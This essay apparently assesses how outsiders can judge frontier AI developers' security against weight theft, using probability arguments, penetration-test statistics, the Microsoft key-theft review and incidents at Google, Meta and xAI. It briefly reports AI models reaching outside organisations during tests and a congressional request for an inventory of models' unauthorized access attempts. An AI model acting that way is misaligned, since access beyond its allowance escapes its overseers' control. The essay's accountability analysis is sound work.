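Suppose an outsider starts with a 20 percent estimate that a thief has taken a particular company's weights. Out of 1,000 such companies, 200 would have lost their weights. If d and r are both 0.5, 50 of those thefts become public and 150 don't. The other 800 companies have nothing to report, so 950 are silent, and 150 of those are victims. Silence therefore lowers the estimate only from 20 percent to about 16 percent.

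If d and r are both 0.9, only 38 thefts stay hidden among 838 silent companies, which is about 4.5 percent. The general formula, with p for the starting estimate, is:

P(theft, given no report) = p(1 − dr) / [p(1 − dr) + (1 − p)]

The inputs are illustrative because nobody knows the true values, but there are reasons to think d and r are both well below 0.9. Intrusions by states often go undetected for years, so d is especially low for recent thefts. California's reporting law doesn't cover a theft of weights until someone gets hurt, which lowers r. If d is 0.5 and r is 0.2, the estimate falls to about 18 percent, so the silence barely changes it.

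The International AI Safety Report's statement is even less reassuring because it covers the whole industry. If five companies each had an independent 20 percent chance of having lost their weights, the chance that at least one had lost them would be about 67 percent. If none of the five had reported a loss, that chance would still be about 58 percent with d and r both at 0.5, and about 21 percent with both at 0.9.

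At the end of September 2026, Representative Ro Khanna asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) for data on all known attempts by China or other hostile actors to access their model weights. Khanna belongs to the minority party in the House and couldn't force the companies to answer. Alper's Reuters story on the letters, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, reports that few cases of stolen weights are known. As of early December, no developer appears to have publicly confirmed one.

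OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many cases of Chinese companies distilling their models, which means training other models on their answers. Distillation is probably easier to detect than theft because the copier has to send questions through the developer's own service, so these reports don't show that distillation is more common.

For Anthropic, r may have risen. The blogger Zvi reports in *AI #195* that its shares started trading on November 19, so the SEC's rule on disclosing material cyber incidents now covers it. A theft of its most valuable models would almost certainly count as material. The rule can't raise d, because a company can't report a theft it hasn't noticed.

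### What failed break-ins prove

A company might say that ten teams tried to break in and none succeeded. If the attempts were comparable and independent, the success rate could still be as high as about 26 percent per attempt, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, ten failures in a row would happen only about one time in 20 (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05).

A success rate of 26 percent would be terrible, because an attacker who made five such attempts would have about a 78 percent chance of getting in at least once. To bring the upper limit down to 5 percent, a company would need 59 failed attempts in a row, and to bring it down to 1 percent, it would need 299.

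Real tests are rarely comparable or independent. If all ten teams use the same tool against the same website, they may all miss the same flaw, and their ten failures count for little more than one. The limit also applies only to attackers like the testers. Ten failures by small security firms are almost no evidence that the developer could stop a state that can bribe an employee and wait for two years.

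A successful attack proves much more than a failed one, because it shows that a way in existed. Hacktron needed only one working route to OpenAI's code, and that route would have been unsafe however many earlier attempts had failed.

Bug bounty results are harder to interpret than commissioned tests because researchers normally report only the attacks that worked. Suppose two companies each paid bounties for five serious flaws last year. If 2,000 skilled people spent months on the first company's systems and 20 people spent a weekend on the second's, the first is probably much more secure, but the published totals would be the same. A fall in reports is just as ambiguous, because the company may have fixed its flaws or researchers may have moved to programs that pay more.

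Anthropic complained that Cathedral's researchers spent several days failing to break into its software. The public rarely learns of such failures. Companies could disclose more of them by paying some researchers for their time and publishing the hours they worked, the systems they tested and the number of attempts that failed.

### What an official review learned about Microsoft

The best example of an official review comes from outside frontier AI. In 2023, hackers linked to China got into email accounts that Microsoft hosted for 22 organisations, including accounts of senior US officials. They used a Microsoft signing key to make login tokens that Microsoft's servers accepted. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a group of government and industry experts, published its report on the case in April 2024.

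In September 2023, Microsoft said publicly that the hackers had probably found the key in a crash dump, a file that records a computer's memory when a program fails. The Board learned that Microsoft had no evidence that a crash dump had contained the key, and still didn't know how the hackers had got it. Microsoft told the Board in November 2023 that its explanation was inaccurate. Customers and journalists relied on that explanation until March 2024, when Microsoft corrected it after the Board had repeatedly asked about a correction.

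The Board also found that Microsoft had stopped manually replacing such keys in 2021 after a major outage, so a key from 2016 still worked. The State Department, one of the victims, noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It based these conclusions partly on a comparison of Microsoft's practices with those of other cloud providers.

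The Board had no power to demand documents and depended on Microsoft's cooperation, but persistent questions from people who understood the technology revealed facts that the company had left out of its own statements. A similar review of the Hugging Face attack could examine why OpenAI's staff let the test continue in June, a question outside the scope of the invited reviewers' work.

In January 2025, the new US administration dismissed the Board's members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. They never finished their report on the intrusions. An official review gives outsiders more information than company statements do, but a government can end it, especially if the reviewers have no legal protection.

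Microsoft scored 49 percent for containment in SaferAI's 2025 rating, the second-best score. The company announced major security reforms after the intrusion, so the score and the Board's criticism could both be fair. But someone who read only the rating would not have known about the stolen key.

### What is known about Google, Meta and xAI

All three have disclosed much less about their security than OpenAI and Anthropic. Outsiders know about it mostly from a few incidents and the companies' own policies.

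Google's framework ties the security it recommends to RAND's levels, which gives outsiders something definite to check. Google's known failures are Linwei Ding's theft of documents and the slow confirmation of a breach by its Gemini model. Google may well be more secure than the younger companies, but that is a guess based on its decades of experience defending large systems. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body inside Google could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

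Meta disclosed that its models had reached outside organisations during Irregular's tests. Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at WhatsApp, alleged in a 2025 lawsuit against Meta that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to WhatsApp users' data. Meta disputed his claims. If they are true, they describe excessive access that a review should remove, but they concern a messaging service and are weak evidence about the security of Meta's AI models. The Institute's index criticises Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids a former employee to criticise the company. Meta's staff have given few accounts of its security, perhaps more because they fear legal trouble than because its security is good.

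xAI has the least public evidence in its favour. It didn't answer the Institute's latest survey, though it had answered every earlier one. In May 2025, the news site KrebsOnSecurity reported that an xAI employee had accidentally published a key that gave access to private models, including some made for SpaceX and Tesla. The security firm GitGuardian had warned the employee in early March, but the key still worked at the end of April. This shows slow removal of access at the time, but a single case from 2025 can't show how secure xAI is now.

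Google, Meta and xAI's owner, SpaceX, are listed companies, so they too have to disclose material cyber incidents to investors. But a very large company could decide not to report a theft of research secrets because it wouldn't affect the share price enough.

In September 2026, three House Democrats asked the heads of all five companies to provide a complete inventory of their models' attempts to access outside systems by October 2, according to Cumhuriyet's *ABD, yapay zeka şirketlerinden yetkisiz sistem ihlallerini talep etti*. None of the companies appears to have published one. Until they do, it would be unfair to rank Google, Meta and xAI above or below OpenAI and Anthropic on the number of known incidents, because OpenAI and Anthropic have also searched harder and published more.

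### Questions to put to any developer

An outsider can ask every developer the same questions and compare the documents that come back.

| Question | Document that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Who can copy the weights, including suppliers and software agents? | A dated list taken directly from the access-control systems, next to the list of approved people |
| Would you know if someone had copied them two years ago? | The results of a search through records of outgoing data, with the date when those records begin |
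| Who last tried to break in at your request, and how far did they get? | The testers' full report, with off-limits systems, hours worked and failed attempts |
| Who noticed each serious incident first? | An incident register with the dates of the event, its detection and the first warning to those affected |
| Which suppliers can reach internal messages or restricted models? | A supplier inventory with permissions and a named owner for each connection |
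| How long do serious flaws stay open? | A list of open flaws by age, and a later test of the repairs |
| How do you know that your test environments are sealed? | A signed connection test from before the latest run |
| When did security last delay a release? | The dated decision, its reason and the condition for lifting the delay |

Not everyone will get to see these documents. Brundage and colleagues note that companies already share sensitive information, under controlled terms, with financial auditors, potential acquirers and professional testers. Large customers and insurers could demand similar access before they sign a contract. Investors can start with the share prospectus. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Rolfes advises them to check it for information on material safety incidents, governance and testing.

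Members of the public can ask for redacted versions. Some material is already public, such as an Anthropic risk report with sections on access controls and model weight security. Readers of such a report can check whether the developer gives dates, numbers and the name of whoever tested the controls, or only says that the controls exist.

Even a developer that keeps its permissions and unfixed flaws secret has little reason to withhold the date of its last outside test, the tester's name and the systems the tester was not allowed to test. If it won't disclose these, a customer should assume the test was narrow or never happened, and limit the data it sends.
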